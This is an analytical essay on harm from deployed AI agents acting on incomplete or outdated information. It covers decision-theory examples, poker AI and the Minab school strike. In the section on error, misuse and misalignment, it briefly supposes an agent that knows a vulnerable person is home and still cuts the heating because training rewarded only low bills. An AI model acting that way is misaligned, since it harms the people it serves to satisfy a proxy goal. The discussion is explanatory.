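# Acting on imperfect information as a near-term risk from deployed AI, compared with superintelligence

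## The claim, its terms and the takeoff accounts it answers

According to the imperfect-information argument, the core near-term risk from artificial intelligence is that systems already in use can do serious harm because they act on incomplete or outdated information, or without knowing facts that are hidden from them. On this view, a sudden leap to machines far more intelligent than people is a lesser near-term risk. "Deployed AI" means systems in real use, or connected to real systems, as opposed to models that researchers study in isolation. Much of the argument concerns agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email, files, computer code or vehicles, with little human input at each step.

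Suppose a woman goes away for a week in January and asks an agent to keep the bills down while her house is empty. The agent controls the thermostat and can read her calendar and email. Her calendar shows the house empty until Sunday, so the agent switches off the heating. But her 84-year-old father moved into the spare room on Tuesday. They arranged this by phone, so the agent had no record of it. He spends a freezing night under two coats, assuming that the boiler has broken. The agent followed a sensible instruction and drew a reasonable conclusion from the records it had, without any malfunction. A far more intelligent system with the same records might well have done the same, unless it had first asked whether anyone was staying.

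### Missing, stale and hidden facts

The father's visit is a hidden fact, meaning that a person or another system knows it but the system that acts has no access to it. A false briefing can also hide a fact, as it would have if the heating installer had wrongly told the agent that the house had frost protection. A missing fact is one that nobody ever observed or recorded. For example, a pipe in the loft may have lost its insulation years ago without anyone noticing, and now it freezes and bursts. A stale fact was true when someone recorded it but has since changed, as it would if the woman filled in her calendar correctly and then cut her trip short.

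The labels matter because the remedies differ. An inspection or a sensor can turn up a missing fact, and a look at the date can catch a stale one, but a hidden fact usually takes a question to the right person. (Decision theory has an exact rule for when such a check is worth its cost.)

Parts of an AI system can also lack information that other parts have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, discusses designs that split a large problem into many small ones. The component that works on a small piece may not have access to the goals and constraints of the whole, and the component that assembles the pieces may have no record of how each one came about. The paper compares this with the Challenger disaster, where upper management did not take the concerns of people lower down seriously enough.

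*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates the circumstances an agent works in from the errors it makes with what it has. The circumstances include information behind a paywall, web pages with false content, and tools whose logs the agent can see only in part. In one example, a customer-service agent that normally looks up a buyer's order history gives generic advice because it has reached a limit on lookups. The order history is then a hidden fact. If the father had emailed his daughter about the visit, and the agent had overlooked the email in her inbox, the fact would have been available and the failure would be one of attention. The two cases look identical from the outside, which will matter when counting them.

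Game theorists use two similar phrases in narrower senses. A game has imperfect information when a player must move without having seen some earlier move, as in poker, where the deal is a move by chance that each player sees only in part. It has incomplete information when the players do not know one another's payoffs or "types", as in a sealed-bid auction where no bidder knows what the painting is worth to the others. The cold house fits neither definition very well, partly because it has no opponent. A poker player also knows which cards are hidden from her and that they come from a deck of 52, whereas the agent at the thermostat had nothing in its records to indicate that it didn't know who was in the house. It was therefore in a worse position than if it had known the question and lacked only the answer.

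### From accidents to agents

No single text sets out the whole argument. Its oldest part comes from work on AI accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described an accident as a case where a system built for a task its designer had in mind "produced harmful and unexpected results". They sorted accidents by cause. The designer may have specified the wrong objective, or may have the right one but find it impractical to consult often. Or the objective may be correct, so that a system with perfect beliefs would behave well, but the system still causes harm because it has too little data, badly chosen data or too crude a model.

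The imperfect-information argument develops from that last case. In 2016 the gaps in a system's information came mostly from its training. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot whose habits, harmless in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor. With today's agents, the gaps come just as often from what the system is given while it works. Amodei and colleagues also wrote that one can discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can make the discussion needlessly speculative. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, evidently worries about both accidents and superintelligence. In September 2026 he proposed coordinated checkpoints on the growth of AI capabilities, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts running systems.

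*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, brought the subject to policymakers. It describes a series of invented disasters. In one, a windstorm disrupts several sensors at a chemical plant. The control software keeps showing "safe" and the operators leave the exhaust vents open, while managers elsewhere in the plant start an unscheduled production run for an urgent customer. Chlorine gas drifts towards the city. In another, navigation apps steer drivers off a blocked freeway and onto side roads that have no traffic because a wildfire has emptied the neighbourhood.

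Arnold and Toner classify the chemical plant story as a failure of robustness (the software received abnormal inputs) and the wildfire story as a failure of specification (the objective left something out). In both stories, though, the software never received the fact that decided the outcome. The imperfect-information argument therefore groups together cases that the accident literature kept apart. The stories are fiction, mostly modelled on smaller real incidents, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it operates.

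A framework that traces failures to the design process also has trouble accounting for facts that no designer handled. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the 2016 problems with real cases to find what the original framework had left out. A phone call between a father and a daughter could reasonably count as one such omission.

In 2025 and 2026, language models gained access to tools on a large scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, and attributes the incidents so far to immature safety practices and trade-offs between capability and security. Perez writes that an AI system's false statements and misread instructions "no longer merely misinform; they produce effects".

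### The premises

Put together from these pieces, the argument runs as follows.

1. Deployed AI systems hold real authority to act. They send messages, change files, move money and steer machines, or they supply the judgement on which people then act.
2. Their picture of the world is always partial.
3. They often fail to notice the gaps, and act as though the picture were whole.
4. They act fast, in many copies at once, and sometimes irreversibly, so an error can do its damage before anyone corrects it.
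5. Serious harm can therefore come from systems of roughly present ability, with no need for superintelligence.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, provides some data on agents' authority to act. The study catalogued 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents and estimated their use from download counts. Tools that change something (edit a file, send an email, make a payment) rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are a rough proxy for use because an agent may never call a downloaded tool. Software work and other computing tasks accounted for 90% of downloads.

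Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more reassuring. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by agents that its customers had built on its Claude models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, a category that includes emailing a customer. Still, that 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 actions. Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest to 67% on the most complex. Claude assigned these labels, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers had built around the model.

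An AI agent acts on incomplete information, but so does everyone, and a critic may reasonably ask why this is a particular concern with machines. Part of the answer is that people learn a great deal that no one writes down. Shah and colleagues give the example of hospitals, where staff often pass on key information by word of mouth. An AI system with access only to the digital records may not know something that everybody on the ward knows.

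The argument depends more on the third premise, which is also more open to doubt. Systems do sometimes detect that they lack information. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its programming agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex work it asked more often than people interrupted it. But the most common reason people interrupted, accounting for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In many of those cases, a person must have happened to catch a gap that the agent had not raised. Anthropic adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

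Arnold and Toner's list of what makes accidents worse is still useful for the fourth premise. Some systems act faster than any person can intervene. Copies of one model run in many places, so a single flaw repeats in all of them. People who have watched a system succeed also stop checking it, which is known as automation bias. Stein similarly points out that many agents run on the same few models, which could make them fail at the same time.

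Perez offers evidence on whether anyone steps in. Two language models from different laboratories coded about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm under rules fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents left after screening, they found no intervention that stopped the system. That figure probably overstates the problem, because an error that someone stops in time is less likely to be reported. With agents, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop them, rather than the legal authority.

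Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion also requires that some of these systems work where the stakes are high. An agent that books restaurants satisfies every premise, but its mistakes will mostly do little harm. The amount of harm depends on where people choose to use these systems, and nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering.

Shah and colleagues see more capable AI as a major part of the remedy, because they attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information. That seems right for the third premise. A more capable agent might recognise that a calendar is a poor guide to who is at home, but it still would not have heard the phone call. People also give agents more authority as their trust grows. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the figure exceeded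 40%. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they had not simply stopped watching.

### Error, misuse and misalignment

The original story is a case of error, but the heating could also have gone off because of misuse or misalignment. Misuse means that a user intends the harm, as when a grandson who wants the old man out of the house tells the agent to cut the heating. In misalignment, the system pursues ends, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. This would be the case if the agent had processed an email about the visit but cut the heating anyway because its training rewarded only low bills.

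Shah and colleagues call this category "mistakes" and distinguish it from misalignment by whether the system "knew" that harm would follow. They use "knew" very broadly, to cover any factor present in the model or its training. In their example of a mistake, an AI system tells a joke about death, which would be funny on most days, to a user who is at a funeral. Nobody had told the system about the funeral, so the cause of the harm lies in the surroundings. An inspector could therefore in principle find misalignment by examining the model alone, but would have to examine the place where the model is used to find the conditions for a mistake.

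A system can make an error in this sense without breaking down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, similarly uses "accidental" to include cases where a system carries out its assigned task effectively and still brings about what its designers wanted to avoid.

The line between mistakes and misalignment is not always clear. Suppose training rewards an agent for finishing tasks and never for stopping to ask. If the agent causes harm because it lacks a fact, the harm is a mistake, since the fact is outside the system, but the habit of not asking is inside it, which points to misalignment on Shah and colleagues' definition. They accept that real cases will often be mixtures, and Stein treats mistakes and misalignment together, since either one does damage only through the tools an agent holds. The overlap is a problem for the imperfect-information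 argument because failing to notice gaps in information is one of its premises, so someone who regards misalignment as the main danger can fairly claim some of the same cases.

### Takeoff and superintelligence

The rival account goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The History of Information entry *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the idea of the singularity to this paper. Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's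 paragraph on the idea. Such a machine is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

Takeoff is a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In current versions, AI systems take over part of the research that improves AI, the improved systems take over more of it, and the loop speeds up. Shah and colleagues consider such a loop plausible, but note that progress could be very fast by the calendar and still come in fairly even steps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into it. Writers who see takeoff as the main danger stress that people would have little time to notice a problem, and that it is hard to supervise a system more capable than its supervisor. They mostly fear misalignment, and so worry about what the system is trying to do much more than about what it has failed to find out.

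### A weak version and a strong one

The imperfect-information argument has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that deployed systems can do serious harm by acting when facts are missing, stale or hidden. One well-documented case would establish this. The strong version is that such harm is the core near-term risk. Supporting it requires comparing this risk with every other, and the claim stays vague until someone defines "core" and "near-term".

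"Core" could mean most common, in the sense that AI now causes more harm this way than any other. This is hard to check because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, and don't contain the activity logs that would show what information an agent had. Without those logs, nobody can reliably tell whether an agent lacked a fact or overlooked it.

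"Core" could instead mean gravest, but Shah and colleagues dispute this strong version of the claim. They consider only harm on a scale that matters to humanity as a whole, and judge mistakes significantly less likely to cause it than misuse or misalignment. They argue that defences strong enough to withstand an adversary should also withstand a mistake, and that ordinary safety engineering has already made disasters on that scale from human error extremely unlikely. They allow two exceptions: research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone recognises the danger, and military use, where extreme stakes combine with pressure to keep up with rivals. They wrote in April 2025, before most of the incidents that now bear on the question.

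The claim can also be read more loosely, to mean that incomplete information about the world is the root cause of many seemingly unrelated failures, so better information would prevent more of them than any other single fix. On that reading, the strong version could be right even if each failure were modest.

"Near-term" can mean within the next few years, or it can describe harm from systems of roughly today's ability, whenever it happens. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI matching the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks will exist by 2030. If they are right, a takeoff might also start in the next few years, so anyone who defends the strong version of the claim using the first meaning is also assuming that a takeoff will not come that soon.

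## How a missing or outdated fact becomes a wrong decision

Both the weak and the strong version of the argument depend on a system treating a doubtful fact as settled and acting on it. Simple arithmetic shows when that is a mistake and how serious the mistake is.

Suppose an electricity company has an AI agent that plans overnight repairs. At each building, the agent can hire a generator for $1,000, or cut the power and save the money. Cutting the power does no harm at a warehouse full of furniture, but at one full of frozen food it ruins the stock and leaves the company $99,000 worse off than hiring the generator would have. The company's records list one warehouse as holding furniture.

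### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the record is right. Let G be the gain from acting when it is right and L the loss from acting when it is wrong, both compared with not acting (here, with hiring the generator). The expected value of acting is

pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive only when p is greater than L/(G + L). In the example L is 99 times G, so the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99. The agent should cut the power only if it is more than 99% sure that the warehouse still holds furniture.

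The threshold depends only on the stakes. If L and G were equal, it would be 0.5, and "probably" would be good enough. The same record could therefore be good enough for sending the tenant a catalogue but not for cutting off the power. The rule assumes that the company can measure gains and losses on one scale and cares about the average result. A company that would go bankrupt from a single $99,000 loss should want to be more than 99% sure.

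### How records decay

An inspector visited the warehouse seven years ago and saw the furniture, so on that day p was 1. Suppose warehouses like this one switch to frozen food at a steady rate of 3% a year. The probability that the record is still correct after t years is then e^(−0.03t), or about 0.81 after seven years. Cutting the power now has an expected value of 0.81 × $1,000 minus 0.19 × $99,000, a loss of about $18,000 (18G).

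An agent that ignores the record's age still takes p to be 1, so it expects to save $1,000 and cuts the power. It will be right about four times in five, which makes it hard to notice that it ignores the age of its records.

The record was too old to justify cutting the power long before its seventh year. At a 3% annual rate of change, a fact lasts 33 years on average, but the probability that it is still true, e^(−0.03t), falls to the required 0.99 after about four months. The same arithmetic applies when the losses are lives, as with the outdated target record that press reports link to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

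Someone has to estimate the 3% rate, which the electricity company could do by revisiting a sample of old addresses. Cho and Garcia-Molina took a similar approach in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, which studied how a local copy of a data source falls behind as the source changes. They collected data from 270 websites for more than four months to test different schedules for refreshing the copy. A steady rate is a simplification, because a tenant with a five-year lease is much more likely to leave in year five than in year two. The agent also can't do the calculation if the record is undated.

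*STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly conflicts with something in an assistant's memory, found that models could recognise an outdated memory and still fail to apply the updated belief. They were also highly susceptible to questions that assumed the old fact was still true. "Schedule the power cut for the furniture warehouse" is a request of this kind, because it assumes that the warehouse still stores furniture.

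### What a check is worth

Suppose the agent could also phone the tenant, and the call would always reveal the truth. There is an 81% chance that the tenant confirms the furniture and the agent saves $1,000, and a 19% chance that the tenant reports frozen food and the agent hires the generator. The expected gain is $810. Without the call, the best choice is to hire the generator and gain nothing, so the call is worth making if it costs less than $810, or 0.81G. Decision theorists call this difference in expected gain the value of information.

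An agent that takes the record as certain will value the call at zero, because it thinks it already knows what the tenant would say. Its mistaken probability therefore leads it to cut the power and also removes any reason to make the call that would have prevented this. For that agent, the call would actually have been worth nearly $19,000, the expected cost of the spoiled stock.

A doctor can likewise treat a patient, test first or do neither. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two probability thresholds for this choice. Testing becomes worthwhile at the lower one, and treating without a test makes sense at the higher one. The warehouse decision has the same two thresholds. If a reliable site visit costs $100, it is worth paying for when p is between 0.10 and about 0.999. p fell below the upper threshold 12 days after the inspection. Because one kind of mistake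 loses far more than the other and a visit costs so little, the agent should hardly ever rely on the record alone.

Checks can be wrong. Suppose the company uses a phone survey that gives the right answer 95% of the time, whatever the warehouse holds. If the survey reports furniture, p rises from 0.81 to 0.988, still just short of 0.99. Neither answer would change the decision, so the survey is worthless by itself. Two such surveys that both reported furniture would raise p above 0.999, but only if their errors were independent; the second would add nothing if both relied on the same old tenant list.

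A fact can also greatly affect the outcome and still not be worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) gives the example of a sweet manufacturer planning a blend. Today's true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so asking about the price gains nothing. The true price of maltose changes the best recipe, so it is worth asking about.

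One study tested four language models on 43 planning tasks with hidden facts. A solver computed which of these facts would change the best plan, and many of those had a twin, a similar-sounding fact that would not. The models could question a simulated human operator before submitting a plan. Their first plans were unworkable on 5–28% of tasks, depending on the model, when they had all the facts from the start, and on 58–98% when they had to ask. The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling which questions were worth asking.

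The set-up made the task somewhat harder for the models because the operator answered only questions about a specific object. A general question such as "any other constraints?" got no useful answer, though a real dispatcher might well have answered it. But when Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it.

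### Many decisions, one source

Suppose the company improves its records until each is 99% reliable, then lets the agent act on 1,000 warehouses. It should expect ten mistakes and has a 0.004% chance of making none. The 990 correct decisions save $990,000 and the ten mistakes cost $990,000, so the company breaks even on average, as expected at the threshold.

If the errors are independent, there will usually be between four and sixteen mistakes, and the company can budget for them. But suppose all 1,000 records came from one spreadsheet, and there is a 1% chance that somebody shifted a column when importing it, making every record wrong. The expected number of mistakes is still ten and the average result is still zero, but the company now has a 99% chance of saving $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $99 million in a single night.

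The shared error is harder to anticipate. A company that ran 50 such batches, each from a new spreadsheet with the same 1% risk, would have a 60% chance of never seeing a mistake, and might reasonably conclude that the system was safe. The harm may also grow faster than the number of mistakes. One spoiled warehouse leads to an insurance claim, but a thousand in one night could leave a region's supermarkets short of food. But a shared error is easier to repair, because correcting the spreadsheet fixes all 1,000 records at once.

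*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of the same language model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters, because the copies tended to be right or wrong together. Their joint market was 67.6% accurate, no better than a single copy at 70.2%. The usual formula for the effective number of independent forecasters is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At the correlation the study measured for copies of one model, about 0.68, even a thousand copies would count as only about 1.5 independent forecasters.

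Switching to another company's model has limited benefit because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them.

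*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of that correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. An event that surprised everyone pushes all three errors the same way, even if the models reasoned independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any finding of excess agreement depends on the baseline. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will seem to agree suspiciously often. This objection matters for explaining why models agree, but it matters little to a company that relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

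### A limit on any reasoner

Two warehouses could have identical records even though one is full of furniture and the other is full of frozen food. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to cut the power at each, with only the records to go on. However clever it is, its decision depends on what it observes, so it must treat both warehouses alike. Choosing at random wouldn't help. If it cuts the power with probability q, it will be wrong at the frozen-food warehouse with probability q and at the furniture warehouse with probability 1 − q, and the two always add up to 1.

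In this sense, intelligence alone does not remove the problem. If p is 0.81 and the old record is the only evidence, the best any reasoner can do, even a superintelligent one, is to hire the generator every time and save nothing. A clerk who can phone to check can expect to save $810, less the cost of the call.

Control theorists worked on decisions of this kind in the 1960s. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) studied how best to control a process without complete information about its current state. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* used the example of maintaining a machine whose internal condition the operator must infer from its output. It proved that, with a finite number of decisions left, the best achievable payoff is a convex, piecewise linear function of the probabilities the operator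 assigns to the machine's possible conditions.

The warehouse is about the simplest case. A graph of the best payoff against p is flat at zero up to p = 0.99, then rises in a straight line to $1,000 at p = 1. A check replaces a middling p with a higher or a lower one. Because the graph never gets less steep as p rises, the average payoff after the check cannot be lower than the payoff before it. So free information never lowers the average payoff of a decision-maker who uses it properly.

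*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this work into artificial intelligence. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, the probability that each action turns one state into another, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each observation. The agent never sees the state directly, so it assigns a probability to every possible state, updates these probabilities after each action and observation, and uses them to choose its next action. In this model, asking a question is another action, with a negative reward and a probability for each possible answer.

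Their best-known example has two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the right door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. With one move left, the agent should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure that door is the right one. This follows from the same rule as before, except that the alternative to acting now loses a point. Hearing the tiger once makes the agent only 85% sure. Over a long game, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent needs a margin of five.

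### What a more capable system gains

An agent can often use its memory to tell apart situations that look identical. In another of Kaelbling and colleagues' examples, a robot is in a row of four cells, three of which look the same, and it starts with no idea which of the three it is in. Because it remembers its own moves, it can be about 74% sure that it is in the last cell after two attempts to move east without seeing the goal.

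Freezers use a lot of power, so a more capable agent at the electricity company might similarly think to check the meter readings, which a less capable agent had but didn't use. Suppose that at 60% of the warehouses with seven-year-old records, the readings have stayed flat, and that this raises p to 0.995 for those warehouses and lowers it to about 0.53 for the rest. The agent can then cut the power at the first group and hire generators for the others. Without phoning anyone, it saves an average of $300 per warehouse across both groups, more than a third of what a perfect check would save.

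A capable system may also be better at deciding when to look for more evidence. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language-model agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it would require from the user. In tests including a guessing game, medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask. The threshold rule also depends on an accurate p, and *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found that agents make better choices about exploring further when they start from calibrated probabilities. Calibration, which researchers can test, means that an agent's confidence matches how often it is right.

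This reply seems largely right to me, and it narrows the imperfect-information argument. An agent's ability determines how close it gets to the limit set by its evidence, and whether it thinks to get more. Ability doesn't help when nothing in the data points to the decisive fact and the agent has no way or no time to ask.

### Why poker is easier

Poker programs show how well machines can handle hidden information. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus, a program that beat four leading professionals in two-player Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands in January 2017. It won by 147 big blinds per thousand hands (a big blind is the larger of the compulsory opening bets). The game has about 10^161 decision points, too many to work through one by one, so Libratus grouped similar situations and played simulated games against itself. After each game, it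 calculated how much better the alternatives would have done and made the better ones more likely in future games. This produced a rough strategy for the whole game, which Libratus refined during play to fit the current situation.

Pluribus extended this to six players. Brown and Sandholm (2019) reported that it won an average of 48 big blinds per thousand hands over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. Before each move after the first betting round, it calculated how it would play every hand it could be holding, so that its bets would not reveal its cards, and then played the move for its actual hand. The computing for its basic strategy would have cost about $144.

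The amount of hidden information is no longer the obstacle either. A Texas hold'em player can hold 1,326 different hands, while the board game Stratego allows more than 10^33 arrangements of concealed pieces. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) built a program called Ataraxos that beat the most decorated Stratego player in history by 15 games to 1, with 4 draws. Part of the program learned to guess the opponent's pieces from practice games in which its guesses could be compared with the true positions.

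Brown and Sandholm expected their methods to carry over to business, security and other areas where people hide information. Sokota and colleagues limit that expectation to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. That condition rules out much of what deployed agents do. The rules of poker specify every possible card and the odds of each deal, and a program can play millions of practice hands in which it eventually learns what was hidden. The POMDP framework likewise assumes a complete and correct model of how the world works.

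No such list exists for the contents of a warehouse. If the agent considers only furniture and frozen food, it assigns zero probability to a tenant who has started keeping tropical fish. Updating multiplies the old probability by the weight of the new evidence, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the meter readings are. The thermostat agent made the same error when it did not consider that the father might be in the spare room.

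Most of today's agents also run on general language models. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that these models perform far below specialised poker programs when they play directly. They became competitive once human experts had written detailed rules that narrowed each choice to a few reasonable actions. Experts can write such rules for poker because they know what situations can arise.

Unlike a poker player, a deployed agent is usually allowed to seek out the information it is missing. The electricity company's agent can phone the tenant, provided it has access to a phone and doubts the record enough to call.

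## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American attack destroyed an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military's records still listed the building as part of the naval base next door. The planners had ways to check old records, and an analyst had spotted the school years earlier. They were also using an AI system that let them prepare targets far faster than in earlier wars.

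The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not released its findings as of 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most public information about the strike therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, and they disagree about how much the AI contributed.

### The morning and the death toll

The Associated Press reconstructed the morning of the strike from video, satellite images and interviews in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Hundreds of pupils were probably in the building when staff learned that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40. Teachers phoned parents and asked them to pick up their children early. One father collected his ten-year-old son, left for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten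 minutes later.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission concluded that two cruise missiles had hit the school and found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, more than 120 of them children.

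Iranian figures are higher and less consistent. The AP took state media's figure of 168 as the total death toll, but Cohen, in the CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, took it as 168 children plus 14 adults. Iranian officials have also given a total of at least 175. The Airwars count is the best supported because it lists a name for each death. Independent checking was hard because Iran had shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, and many of the bodies were beyond recognition.

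### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of the base, which the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps uses. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up to separate the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field and play areas appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Officials told the newspaper that they did not know exactly when the building became a school.

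A U.S. Senate letter (2026), which 25 senators sent to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 13 July, summarizes press reports about the site. According to those reports, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Other staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but none of them updated the database.

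Nobody has publicly explained why those reviews failed. Reviewers may have been asking whether the compound as a whole was still in military use. Because the base next door was, they could have answered correctly and still left the school on the list.

Old imagery, which is also part of the usual explanation, may explain less than it seems to. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, cites New York Times reporting that planners used seven-year-old pictures, which would date them to about 2019. Yet a Bloomberg investigation of the strike, published in September 2026, found that a 2018 satellite image already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter post, recounts that investigation at length. If both dates are right,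 someone who examined even the old pictures closely, or compared them with earlier ones, could have recognized the school.

### The database and the checks

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the authoritative target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). Drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, The Decoder reports that the system dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. A more automated replacement, called MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the MIDB, so a correction recorded in one of them may never reach the people who plan strikes. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years out of date, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, drew attention to long-standing deficiencies in the system.

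The DIA passed on data that labelled the Minab school as a military target, and officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, used it to produce coordinates. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The New York Times also reported that Iran's navy had historically been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. That might help explain why nobody kept the school's entry up to date.

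The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools, mosques and similar sites, which could have protected the school even with the first list wrong. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the AP that staff there knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that Hegseth's cuts to the office stopped them from updating it.

Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is separate from a commander's approval of a strike, which decides whether the target is lawful and worth hitting. A commander can make that decision carefully and still rely on a false description of the target. Vetting is optional under US doctrine, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before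 the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone started formal vetting.

Human reviewers should also have checked the target shortly before the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, writes that when planners choose targets in advance, reviewers usually go over each one in the final 24 to 48 hours. If they notice something odd, they can send it for analysis by computer vision, software that compares images pixel by pixel and picks out changes. The weakness of this arrangement is that the more sensitive check happens only after a person becomes suspicious. A reviewer with the old description and a single recent photograph would have had little reason for suspicion.

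In July, three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly prompted staff to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the attack on the school.

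The commanders had a legal reason to take such warnings seriously, because the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026). What is feasible depends partly on how much time the attacker has, and the senators observed that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Because a school building does not move, the military could have checked it at any point in those weeks, or in the seven years after the analyst's note.

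### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System is Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data in one program. It takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in an interview with GZERO Media (2026). Planners can click and drag to do work that once took hours or days. The software can suggest possible targets, help staff rank them, and recommend which munitions to use and how much fuel an attack needs. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents within it.

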